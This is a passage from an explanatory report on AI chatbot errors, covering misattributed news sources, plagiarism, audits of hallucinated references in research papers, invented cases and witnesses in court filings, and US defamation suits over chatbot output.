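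The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 the highest, at 94%. ChatGPT identified the wrong article 134 times out of 200, signalled doubt only 15 times and never declined to answer. DeepSeek credited the wrong source 115 times out of 200. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages.

Even when a tool found the right article, it sometimes linked to a copy on Yahoo News or AOL, so the original publisher did not get the link or the traffic. Licensing deals did not guarantee better attribution. The San Francisco Chronicle's owner had a partnership with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified only one of the ten excerpts from the newspaper.

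Few people use chatbots to identify an excerpt, and the researchers ran each query only once. The test shows how well the tools could name a source when asked, not how often they credit the sources of an ordinary answer.

The second test came closer to ordinary use. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages and found a significant sourcing problem in 31%, such as a missing source, a claim that the cited page did not support, or a false statement about where the information came from. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% for both Copilot and Perplexity.

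Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. It made incorrect or unverifiable claims about its sources in 54%, usually with a phrase such as "according to"; no other assistant did this in more than 4%. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini repeatedly credited CBC News, but none of its five links led there. The prompts may have encouraged this, since they included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible.

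Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. This is almost the reverse of plagiarism, because the broadcaster gets credit for something it may never have reported, and it can do more damage than a missing credit.

The broadcasters had an interest in the result, because they were judging how AI companies treated their own journalism and are pressing regulators to act. They also reported that, among the answers the BBC judged, the share with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% in its first study to 37% in this one. EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. The assistants have changed a great deal since mid-2025, so neither test is a reliable guide to their current error rates.

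### Can a model plagiarise?

Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Provenance Problem*, imagine a scholar who uses a paragraph from ChatGPT that closely follows an obscure 1975 paper by someone called Smith. The scholar has never heard of Smith, and ChatGPT does not mention her. Plagiarism normally gives one person unearned credit and denies another person credit they have earned. Disclosing the use of ChatGPT addresses the first wrong, but Smith still gets no credit. And if a critic found an error in Smith's argument in 1978, later readers won't know to look for the criticism.

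The best argument that a model can plagiarise is that plagiarism does not require intent. People sometimes remember an idea, forget where they read it and believe it is their own. According to Earp and colleagues, most scholarly codes treat plagiarism as misconduct whether or not the copying was intentional. In Gupta and Pruthi's study, the research agent, not a person, chose the ideas, reworded them and left out the references, so if plagiarism took place, it is natural to say that the agent committed it. The University of Mississippi's *Can Artificial Intelligence Plagiarize?*, an article about Lee and colleagues' experiments, called language models "guilty of plagiarism".

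It is hard to call a chatbot guilty of plagiarism. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* argues that only an agent whose actions are its own commitments can be morally responsible, and that a model's outputs are not commitments of this kind. Earp and colleagues argue more simply that punishing a language model would be absurd and an apology from it would be meaningless. A model also has no career that stolen credit could advance. The person who publishes the text gets the credit, and usually has the last chance to check it.

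Northwestern University's *Policing Plagiarism of Ideas in Generative AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) reports that Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern and David Resnik of the US National Institutes of Health want definitions of research misconduct to state that a person can commit it when using AI tools. Someone who does no background research and does not review the output carefully would then have no excuse. This gives users a reason to check, but they may still not find the source. The detectors failed to find it, and a conscientious scholar could spend a day in the library without coming across Smith. Under the US federal rule, which requires at least recklessness, that scholar has probably not committed misconduct, although the paper still contains Smith's idea.

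Most of the disagreement disappears if "plagiarised" describes a text and "plagiarist" describes a person. A model can produce plagiarised text, and whether anyone is to blame depends on how the idea got there. Earp and colleagues put most of the blame on users who gave the model Smith's paper and then failed to cite it. If the model found the paper through a search, the source could be traced, and the missing credit may be a fault in the product that its developer could correct. If the idea came from the model's weights, usually nobody can trace it. With a paper as obscure as Smith's, the model might have produced the same paragraph even if she had never written the paper.

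## Invented references and evidence in papers, courts and official reports

Invented references are easier to count than borrowed ideas, because a program can search catalogues of published work for each title. Researchers have therefore checked the reference lists of millions of papers. Most of what we know about invented references in court comes from cases in which a judge noticed them.

### How the largest audit works

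Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. arXiv (physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities) host preprints, which are papers posted before a journal has reviewed them. PubMed Central archives journal articles, mostly in biomedicine. The researchers looked only for titles that do not exist, so a reference with a real title and made-up authors would normally go undetected.

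Their software extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large catalogues of research. It accepted any sufficiently similar title, which matched 95.1% of the references. Many of the rest were non-academic sources or titles that the software had misread. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, flagged entries that were probably not academic. Removing these reduced the unmatched share to 2.33%, and a second attempt at reading the titles reduced it to 1.54%. The researchers then looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar and accepted those that had a clear record there or that several papers cited consistently.

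A reference that remains unmatched after these checks may still be real. The author may have garbled the title, or the work may have appeared somewhere that no catalogue covers. Mohammad Hosseini, who wants misconduct rules to cover the use of AI tools, told Nature that citations already contained "so many inaccuracies" before generative AI.

Zhao and colleagues therefore estimate how common hallucinated references are overall, without labelling any single reference as hallucinated. The share of references with no match was fairly stable until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they attribute only the increase above that level to language models. Suppose 0.5% of references had no match in 2021 and 0.9% have none today (both numbers are hypothetical). The estimated share of invented references would then be 0.4%, and an unmatched reference picked at random would have a 44% chance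 of being invented.

This subtraction removes any error that the software makes equally often every year, including mistakes by GPT-4o-mini. Other changes since 2022 could still distort the estimate. It will be too high if, for example, authors now cite more work that is too recent for the catalogues to list. But that would not easily explain why, across arXiv's subfields, the rate of hallucinated references rose with the estimated use of language models in writing abstracts (a correlation of 0.44). Individual papers showed the same pattern.

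### One reference in a few hundred

By August 2025, the last month in the data, the estimated rates were as follows.

| Collection | Papers checked | Hallucinated share of references | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 374,807 (a 10% sample) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

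These rates are far below those in laboratory tests, probably because people still find most references themselves. But on SSRN, about one in 52 references was hallucinated.

The researchers estimate 146,932 hallucinated references in the four collections for the whole of 2025. Their data stop in August, so the estimate assumes that the trend continued until December. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where they checked one paper in ten and evidently scaled up the result. The estimate could therefore be off by a good deal, but the worldwide total is probably higher because the four collections contain only part of the scientific literature.

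The steepest rise in invented references began in mid-2024, about 18 months after the release of ChatGPT. Researchers were already using chatbots to polish their prose in early 2023. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the later rise came with AI search and research assistants, which supply references automatically. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it is plausible, because wider use can increase the total number of invented references even if the tools invent them less often.

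The invented references are spread thinly across many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points over the period, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. On PubMed Central, the rises were 1.4 and 0.02 points. SSRN had a larger rise in papers with at least half their references unmatched, at 2.0 points, but the share with up to a tenth unmatched still rose more, by 7.4 points.

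Laboratory tests had suggested that invented references would be more clustered, with some chatbot-written reviews full of them and others almost free of them. Authors probably spread them out by taking a few suggestions from a chatbot and finding the other references themselves. This makes spot checks less useful. If one reference in a list of 40 is invented, an editor who looks up five at random will find it only one time in eight.

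A separate audit of biomedical papers, led by Maxim Topaz, who also led the test of 26 models, found a similar rise but much lower rates. Fortune (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fake reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. In the four collections that Zhao and colleagues studied, the share of papers with an unmatched reference rose by between 2 and 23 percentage points. Even the smallest of these increases is about nine times the audit's 2025 rate. Some of the gap may come from different counting methods, because a statistical excess can include references that nobody could individually prove to be fake. The evidence for a steep rise is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular rate.

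### Who cites invented papers and who gets the credit

Since the researchers did not know which unmatched references were invented, they could not simply compare authors who had cited fakes with authors who had not. They gave each unmatched reference a probability p of being a hallucination and a probability q of being an ordinary matching failure, with p + q = 1. For references that matched, both were zero. They then fitted the equation

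y = α + γ + δ + βp + θq + ε

Here y is a trait such as the number of papers an author has published. γ and δ account for differences between fields and between months, and ε is whatever remains unexplained. The coefficient of interest is β, the difference in y between a hallucinated reference and comparable real ones after θ accounts for ordinary errors.

Last authors on papers with hallucinated references had published much less before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers. The gap was 62% on arXiv, 63% on bioRxiv, 73% on SSRN and 27% in PubMed Central. People writing alone or in small teams also had higher rates of hallucinated references. An inexperienced author knows less of the literature and is less likely to notice that a cited paper does not exist, and a lone author has no coauthor who might notice.

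By 2025 the same authors had largely caught up in output. Relative to the comparison group, their publication counts had risen by a factor of 1.3 in PubMed Central and 3.1 on SSRN. Zhao and colleagues see this as consistent with other evidence that language models help less experienced researchers publish more, so the people most likely to cite fakes now also write many papers. Some of the increase may just reflect normal career progress, since many people who had published little by 2022 were about to start their careers.

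An invented paper can have a real person's name on it. Authors named in hallucinated references were 22% less likely than usual to match an existing researcher. Those who matched had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than researchers named in real references from the same month and field, and were 6.4 percentage points more likely to have male names. Prominent scientists' names appear more often in a model's training data, which may be why the model attaches them to papers they never wrote.

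The real references in the affected papers were also skewed towards prominent authors, though the researchers call this evidence only suggestive. If the finding holds up, this bias may matter more than the fakes, because chatbots suggest many more real papers than invented ones, and checking whether the papers exist would not reveal the bias.

### What moderators and journals miss

Volunteers and automated tools screen submissions to arXiv. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected and found that the share of hallucinated references in them had reached 2.2% by August 2025, several times the rate in accepted papers. The moderators do not systematically check reference lists, so they probably rejected these manuscripts for other faults. An estimated 78.8% of all invented references submitted to arXiv were in manuscripts that had no such obvious faults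 and passed moderation.

Journals also missed most hallucinated references. The researchers traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, which still contained 85.3% of the hallucinated references. This sample excludes preprints that journals rejected, including any rejected because of fake references, so journals may stop more than 15% of them. But peer reviewers evidently do not routinely look up references.

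A journal's standing offers only limited reassurance. The 10% of biomedical journals with the highest impact had markedly lower rates, and the bottom 10% had markedly higher ones. Among the rest, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear pattern.

Published fakes can also make later checks less reliable. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and the audit found a growing number of these entries for works that cannot be traced. A careless checker who finds such an entry may conclude that the paper exists. The audit has a similar weakness because it accepts a title that several papers cite, so it would miss a fake that had already spread that far.

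Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that their software can give wrong results for references to niche publications and references in heavily mathematical papers, and that its coverage is poor in fields whose references omit titles. Nor does it check whether a real source supports the sentence that cites it. They believe citations that fail this test are more common than invented titles.

### Nearly 300 conference papers

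Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, instead looked for individual fake references in all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language technology. Researchers who publish there should know better than most people that language models invent references.

The researchers extracted 741,656 references and kept those that mentioned arXiv or one of the field's conferences. Software compared the titles with four catalogues and flagged any reference whose best match had a similarity score below 0.9 out of 1. This left 4,104 suspicious references in 2,950 papers, which the researchers checked by hand, following links and searching the web. They counted a reference as hallucinated if they found no such work, or if they found a similar one but at least two key details, such as the authors and page numbers, matched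 no reliable source. After finding one fake in a paper, they moved on to the next.

They confirmed invented references in 295 papers. The number rose from 20 in 2024 (0.28% of that year's papers) to 275 in 2025 (2.59%). More than half of the 295 came from EMNLP 2025, which had 154 (3.7% of its papers), including 105 in the main programme or its companion volume, Findings. One invented reference carried the note "Anticipated for NeurIPS 2024".

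The hand check was essential because 90% of the papers the software flagged had no confirmed fake. In papers with only one suspicious reference, the suspicion was confirmed 5% of the time, compared with 77% in papers with four or more. A single flagged reference is therefore worth looking up but is a poor reason to accuse anyone, while several in the same paper deserve more attention. The high rate of false alarms also shows why Zhao and colleagues had to subtract a baseline.

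The two audits cannot be compared directly, since one estimates a share of references and the other counts papers. Sakai and colleagues can show that a particular reference is fake, which is not possible from a statistical excess. But they skipped references to other kinds of publication, and they have no data from before ChatGPT to show how many fake references people produced without it. They regard their count as a minimum. They oppose automatic penalties because an author may have copied a fake reference from Google Scholar or a reference manager without using a chatbot.

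### Invented cases in court

The first famous court case was *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline in New York. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions, the claimant's lawyers cited at least six decisions that did not exist. They had used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them little access to federal cases. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). In June 2023 he fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake decision.

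The lawyers might have faced only an embarrassing correction if they had looked up the decisions in a law library when the other side first complained. Instead, they tried to check the decisions by asking ChatGPT, the source of the error, for the text.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a problem for courts. By 23 November 2026 it contained 2,334 cases, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). A case qualifies if a court or tribunal has found, or at least implied, that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's allegation is not enough, although Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. Hicks notes that most of the cases involve people representing themselves.

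Lawyers keep citing invented cases, some even after a warning. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that in April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer whose briefs cited numerous non-existent cases. An earlier filing of his had included a made-up precedent, and he had promised that it would not happen again.

In England, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies relied on a ruling that an AI tool had invented and attributed to a senior judge. This was one of at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 involving undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found the cases by searching published judgments.

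### Invented witnesses

The fabrications in a New Mexico murder appeal went beyond fake precedents to police testimony, which ChatGPT had invented. Stephen Aarons, a private lawyer, represented a man sentenced to life for killing the mother of his children. Scarcella (2026), in *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*, reports that Aarons gave ChatGPT a computer-generated trial transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary". He filed the resulting brief without checking it. In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court held him in contempt, fined him $5,000 and referred him to a disciplinary board. Aarons called it an honest mistake and told Reuters that he had not understood how far AI could "hallucinate" facts.

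The court identified four witnesses in the brief who did not exist, two of them police officers. According to Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026), it also identified three other people whose testimony in the brief was false. One of these three supposedly testified that the defendant had threatened him. The lawyer had therefore submitted invented evidence against his own client to the court deciding the client's appeal.

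Aarons had given the model a record of the trial, but that did not make its summary reliable. Errors in a computer-generated transcript might explain a misspelt name, but would be unlikely to explain four extra witnesses. A search for fake precedents would not have helped either, because the court described the brief's two errors about case law as misrepresentations of real decisions. Someone had to compare the brief with the trial record to find the invented witnesses.

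### Police, prosecutors and government

Public authorities have made similar mistakes, and courts and readers tend to give their documents more credit than they give to a litigant's.

In an English case of grievous bodily harm, a police officer uploaded a transcript of interviews with a mother to Microsoft's Copilot and asked it for a victim personal statement, in which a victim or relative tells the court how a crime has affected them. The officer requested the highest possible sentence and "the most tear-jerking" statement. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that the Court of Appeal left the offender's four-year sentence in place but said that no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. The reports do not establish that Copilot invented any facts. But such a statement is evidence of what a person feels, and a chatbot told to make it as moving as possible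 may add feelings the person never expressed.

In November 2026 two High Court judges criticised a senior Crown Prosecution Service prosecutor who had cited a non-existent case. They called her explanation "unsatisfactory", according to a Guardian report that guestposter (2026) quotes in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. If so, a person can pass on a chatbot's invention without opening a chatbot, by trusting the text at the top of the search results.

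Government reports can also contain invented references. Zhao and colleagues point to a prominent US report on children's health, whose fake citations Trump administration officials played down. They argue that such errors are probably more common and harder to detect outside science, because no index lists the factual claims in a policy memo. That seems right for claims without a reference. When a government report cites a study, readers can look it up in the usual catalogues, but no editor or opposing lawyer has the job of checking.

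### Why a register of cases does not give a rate

The 2,334 cases are a count of detected errors. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many documents people filed, how many of those they prepared with AI, and how many invented citations nobody noticed. A case enters the database only if someone spots the fake, the court mentions it in a decision and Charlotin finds that decision. Robert notes that his coverage of the United States is particularly strong because court information is easier to get there, so the database cannot show whether American lawyers are more careless than others.

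The number of detected cases can rise while the models improve. In this example, all the numbers are made up:

| | Early | Later | Later still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filings prepared with AI | 50,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 |
| Share containing an invented case | 1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Filings containing an invented case | 500 | 1,200 | 400 |
| Share of these that reach the register | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| Cases in the register | 100 | 600 | 240 |

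Between the first two periods, the risk in each AI-assisted filing falls by more than half, but the register grows sixfold because more people use AI and courts catch more fakes. In the last period, the models improve enough to outweigh the growth in use.

KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports a Stanford study of civil lawsuits filed in two Californian counties in 2026. Excluding debt collection cases, more than a third showed signs of AI use, though Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* notes in its full title that proving it "is another matter". Even if the true share is well below a third, there are now far more chances for a case invented by a chatbot to reach a judge than there were in 2023.

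Charlotin's total rose quickly at first, from 149 in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). The article argues that if people had simply become better at identifying cases, more should have turned up from 2023 and 2024. This argument is weak because judges and opposing lawyers check the filings in front of them and have little reason to go back through cases that ended years ago. Greater vigilance would therefore mainly increase the number of new cases.

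The number of cases began to fall in 2026. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin, who has collected the most cases, attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and thinks there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

The decline is probably real, but the latest figures may exaggerate it. The quarterly numbers for 2026 add up to 1,390, while the total has grown by about 1,640 since mid-December 2025. The other 250 or so are presumably older cases that were found later. If so, more cases from the recent quarters will also be found later. The total is cumulative, so it will keep rising even if the models improve.

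Other registers use different rules for what to include. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reached 100 cases for the United Kingdom in October by including suspected as well as confirmed cases. Some suspected cases may not involve AI, since people also produce false citations without it. In December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court found that a brief in a criminal appeal cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer could not explain them but denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief, and the court did not determine where they came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that another tracker, run by Axis Intelligence, still listed the appeal as an AI incident.

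According to Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026), the law professor Benjamin Sobel and two colleagues searched millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025 for invalid case citations and found no spike after chatbots arrived. One reason they offer is that people often make citation errors themselves. An American case citation consists largely of volume and page numbers, so a single wrong digit can make a real case look fake. If lawyers make enough of these errors, a few thousand invented citations would not noticeably raise the total.

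Their result is a reason not to take for granted Zhao and colleagues' expectation that courts would be worse affected than science. But invented cases could still be common in filings prepared with AI, because filings prepared without it would lower the overall rate. To measure how common they are, researchers would need to take a random sample of recent filings, identify those prepared with AI, and look up every cited case by hand.

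## American defamation suits over chatbot output

When a chatbot invents a crime, it harms the person accused, who may never see the answer, whereas an invented precedent mostly harms the people who rely on it. Few of those accused have sued. In *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy in June 2026, Eugene Volokh counted two new suits as the eighth and ninth in US courts over allegedly defamatory AI output. Reason's list of his posts on the subject, *Large Libel Models*, has since added a ruling in an older case but no tenth suit.

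These suits are far fewer than the court cases in Charlotin's database, but that does not mean chatbots rarely defame people. Usually only the person who asked the question reads a chatbot's answer. To sue, a person accused in an answer must learn of it and find a reader who can testify.

As of October 2025, no US court had awarded damages in a defamation suit over chatbot output, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. The main rulings of 2026 decided which claims could go ahead and in which court, but not who was liable.

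### How the false statements arose

In the best-known suits, the accusation had no basis. The radio host Mark Walters sued after ChatGPT told a journalist that a lawsuit accused him of embezzling from the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. That lawsuit had nothing to do with him. Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, has sued twice. He sued Meta in 2025 over its chatbot's false statement that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They settled that August, according to *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* (Brittain, 2025). His second suit, against Google, is over a long series of invented crimes attributed to him.

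Some falsehoods combine facts about two people, as with the two men named Battle. A federal judge sent Jeffery Battle's suit against Microsoft to arbitration in 2024, so the court did not rule on defamation.

James Keene's suit against Google may involve a similar mix-up. Keene is a former prisoner who helped the FBI, and the television series *Black Bird* dramatises his attempt to get a confession from a suspected serial killer. Bot Mutiny's *Keene v. Google* (2026) reports his allegation that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. One Overview credited the life sentence to Wikipedia, but Keene says the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. Google's system may have attributed the suspect's history to him, although nobody has established that.

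The two suits that Volokh counted in June 2026 are about AI products allegedly exaggerating real accusations. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, had brought a civil case against Sergii Grybniak, alleging that he failed to register a sale of crypto tokens and misled investors. The judge ruled against him on registration but found that the fraud allegations depended on disputed facts. Grybniak then settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the final judgment included a $100,000 penalty. He has sued Google and X, alleging that their AI products said a federal court had found him responsible for fraud or deceptive conduct. Volokh thinks the output from X's chatbot Grok seems correct in attributing the fraud claim to the SEC but incorrect in adding a court ruling.

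Volokh notes that newspapers often face claims of this sort. The defendant can also argue that the statement was substantially true, which would not work if the statement were a pure invention. A court would have to decide how differently a regulator's allegation of fraud and a judge's finding of fraud would affect Grybniak's reputation.

### Walters v. OpenAI

Walters filed the first of these suits in June 2023, in Gwinnett County, Georgia. Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* recounts that OpenAI's early defence suggested ChatGPT's outputs are "probabilistic" and so can never really be statements of fact. OpenAI also argued that the journalist, Fred Riehl, had not understood the statement about Walters as defamatory, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. Judge Tracie Cason let the case continue in January 2024, according to Brown and Hummel's *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss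 AI Defamation Suit* (2024). After the two sides had gathered evidence, the court ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025 without a trial.

The law professor Eric Goldman describes the decision in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. The court first asked whether a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the output as fact. Riehl had seen ChatGPT produce "flat-out fictional responses" before. OpenAI had warned him repeatedly about mistakes, and he knew the lawsuit was more recent than the version of ChatGPT he was using. Within 90 minutes he had worked out that the accusation was false. The court concluded that such a reader would not have believed the output without trying to verify it.

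This part of the ruling depends heavily on Riehl's experience with ChatGPT and his seat on the foundation's board, which made him unusually well placed to recognise a false story about its money. A listener who asked ChatGPT about Walters out of curiosity might have believed the story.

The court also found that OpenAI was not at fault under either standard that might have applied. Negligence required evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and Walters offered none. He argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would hallucinate. The court replied that this would make the company liable for every error, however careful it had been, which is strict liability rather than negligence.

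Walters's programme attracts 1.2 million listeners per 15-minute segment, by his own account. The court considered him a public figure, so he had to meet the harder standard of actual malice, which requires a knowing or reckless falsehood. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made "industry-leading" efforts to reduce errors, and Walters did not challenge this evidence.

Walters also had no damages to recover. He conceded that he had suffered no actual loss, and Georgia law ruled out punitive damages because he had not asked OpenAI for a retraction. He could not rely on a presumption of harm either, because his admission contradicted it. The accusation also concerned a matter of public interest, and presumed damages in such cases require actual malice.

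Goldman thinks Walters should never have brought the case and that its weakness limits what anyone can learn from it. He points out that if warnings are enough to defeat a claim, lawsuits of this kind will fail. But the ruling rested on several grounds, and a future claimant could avoid most of them by finding a reader who believed the accusation, proving a loss and hiring an expert. The decision also came from a Georgia trial court, so it does not bind judges in other states.

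### Starbuck v. Google

Starbuck's suit, unlike Walters's, involves earlier complaints to the chatbot's maker. Judge Meghan Adams's opinion in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) sets out his version of events. In December 2023 he learned that Bard, then Google's chatbot, was linking him to a white supremacist. He complained on X, tagging Google's chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. He complained again there in February 2024, the month Google merged Bard into Gemini. The employee then wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned.

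Google's legal department received two letters from Starbuck in 2025, the second dated 12 August. The suit concerns 22 outputs produced between 14 August and 17 October, which falsely accused him of sexual assault, pretending to have served in the military, and shooting a man in the leg, among many other things. Google does not contend that any of these accusations is true.

A Google spokesman told reporters that most of the claims related to Bard hallucinations that the company had worked to address in 2023, according to Carrier Management (2025). Claims Journal also describes the ruling as being about Bard. But Starbuck dates all 22 outputs to 2025, well after Google had dropped the Bard name, and uses events in 2023 mainly to show that the company knew about the problem.

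Google asked the Delaware court to dismiss the suit, and on 24 July 2026 Adams refused. At this stage a judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks whether he could conceivably win. Adams notes that this standard is easier to meet than the federal one, which requires a claim to be plausible. She has not found that Google defamed anyone. She also did not have to decide whether an AI output can be defamatory, because Google had agreed, for the purposes of the motion only, that it can.

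A libel claim requires publication, which means communicating the statement to someone other than its subject. Starbuck therefore has no claim over any output that only he saw. Google argued that he had not identified who received the outputs, and it said publicly that he had deliberately misused its tools to obtain them.

His main evidence on this point came from the chatbot. According to the complaint, Google's AI "admitted" giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 unique users. Google objected that he could not call its AI a habitual source of falsehoods and then rely on it for this number. Adams replied that accepting the objection would mean assuming that the AI's output was never true, and the rules do not allow that inference in Google's favour at this stage. She thought it at least possible that the system tracks its users, had counted them correctly and had not been manipulated.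 She then inferred that some of those users had received some of the 22 outputs.

The number is close to worthless as evidence of how many people read the accusations. A language model can make up a seven-digit number as easily as a birthday, and unless Google had connected the chatbot to its usage records, it had no data on how many people saw them. Discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could provide a real figure from those records. Adams acknowledges that proving who received the outputs may be difficult.

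Starbuck also alleges that his children and colleagues received false statements, and that two people approached him in person, one asking about assault allegations and the other believing he had taken part in the Capitol riot. Google objected that he had not named these two people, but Adams found no rule requiring him to. Delaware law does not require a reader to have believed the statement, so the argument that succeeded against Walters carries less weight there.

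Both sides agree, for now, that Starbuck is a public figure, so he will eventually need clear and convincing evidence that the people at Google responsible for the outputs acted with actual malice. Google argued that its warnings to users ruled out malice, and that Starbuck had not described what his letters contained or shown that they reached the right people.

Adams found it possible that the letters identified the same 22 statements, that the responsible staff received them, and that those staff could have acted but did nothing. Google had not produced the letters either, so she would not assume the worst about them. The first possibility seems unlikely, because the second letter was dated two days before the earliest of the 22 outputs. At most, Starbuck could have complained about the same accusations in earlier answers.

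Adams also allowed Starbuck to rely on another "admission", in which the chatbot said that Google had deliberately engineered a bias against people its executives disagreed with. That statement is no more reliable than the user count. Adams called the theory sensational, and she expects discovery to show how Starbuck obtained the statement. His allegation that the AI made up its sources probably helps him more, since courts have treated fabrication as possible evidence of malice.

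**Damages.** Google argued that the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, should apply, and that Tennessee does not presume that a defamatory statement caused harm. Adams did not need to choose between the two states' laws, because Tennessee accepts emotional distress as harm and Starbuck says he fears that someone who believes the accusations will attack him or his family.

Walters's suit also survived a motion to dismiss, but he lost 16 months later. Starbuck has a better record of complaints than Walters had and claims to have found people who read the chatbot's output, but his suit survived in July in large part because Delaware's standard for such motions is lenient. He will have to replace the chatbot's statements about itself with evidence from Google.

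### Named readers and cancelled contracts

Keene's suit includes some details that Starbuck's lacks. In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin, of the federal court in Chicago, allowed part of it to proceed, and Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. It names people who he says saw the same or similar results. He complained to Google twice in May 2025, and he alleges that the company privately apologised for an "unknown error" by its AI. Yet on 15 June 2026, according to the complaint, an AI Overview still described him as serving a life sentence without parole. By September the Overviews were allegedly calling him a former drug "kingpin" instead, which he also denies.

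The amended complaint puts the minimum claim at $2.5 million on its first page and apparently at $250 million later, without explaining the difference. Bot Mutiny stresses that the complaint's allegations are unproven. Google had not yet responded to them in mid-October.

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, makes the clearest claim of financial harm. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* reports that the company sued in March 2025 because an AI Overview had falsely stated that Minnesota's attorney general was suing it for deceptive practices. The complaint alleges that the sources the Overview cited did not support this statement, which would make it a miscitation as well as a fabrication. Customers cancelled contracts afterwards, and Wolf River is seeking more than $100 million.

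If the company can link the cancellations to the Overview, it will have evidence that Walters lacked, showing that readers believed the statement and that it lost money as a result. Causation may still be hard to prove, because customers cancel for many reasons and few record what they read beforehand.

Google moved the case to federal court, but in January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota state court because Google had missed a deadline, according to Reason. The ruling did not decide whether Google is liable.

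### Whether warnings defeat a claim

Google has made the same argument about warnings in Illinois as in Delaware. According to Mealey's *Google* (2026), Google argued in Keene's case that ordinary users would not believe AI Overviews convey facts, given their disclaimers, and described the Overviews as starting points for research. The argument has some merit, because a statement's meaning depends on its context, and someone who has just read that the AI may make mistakes has a reason to check a surprising accusation.

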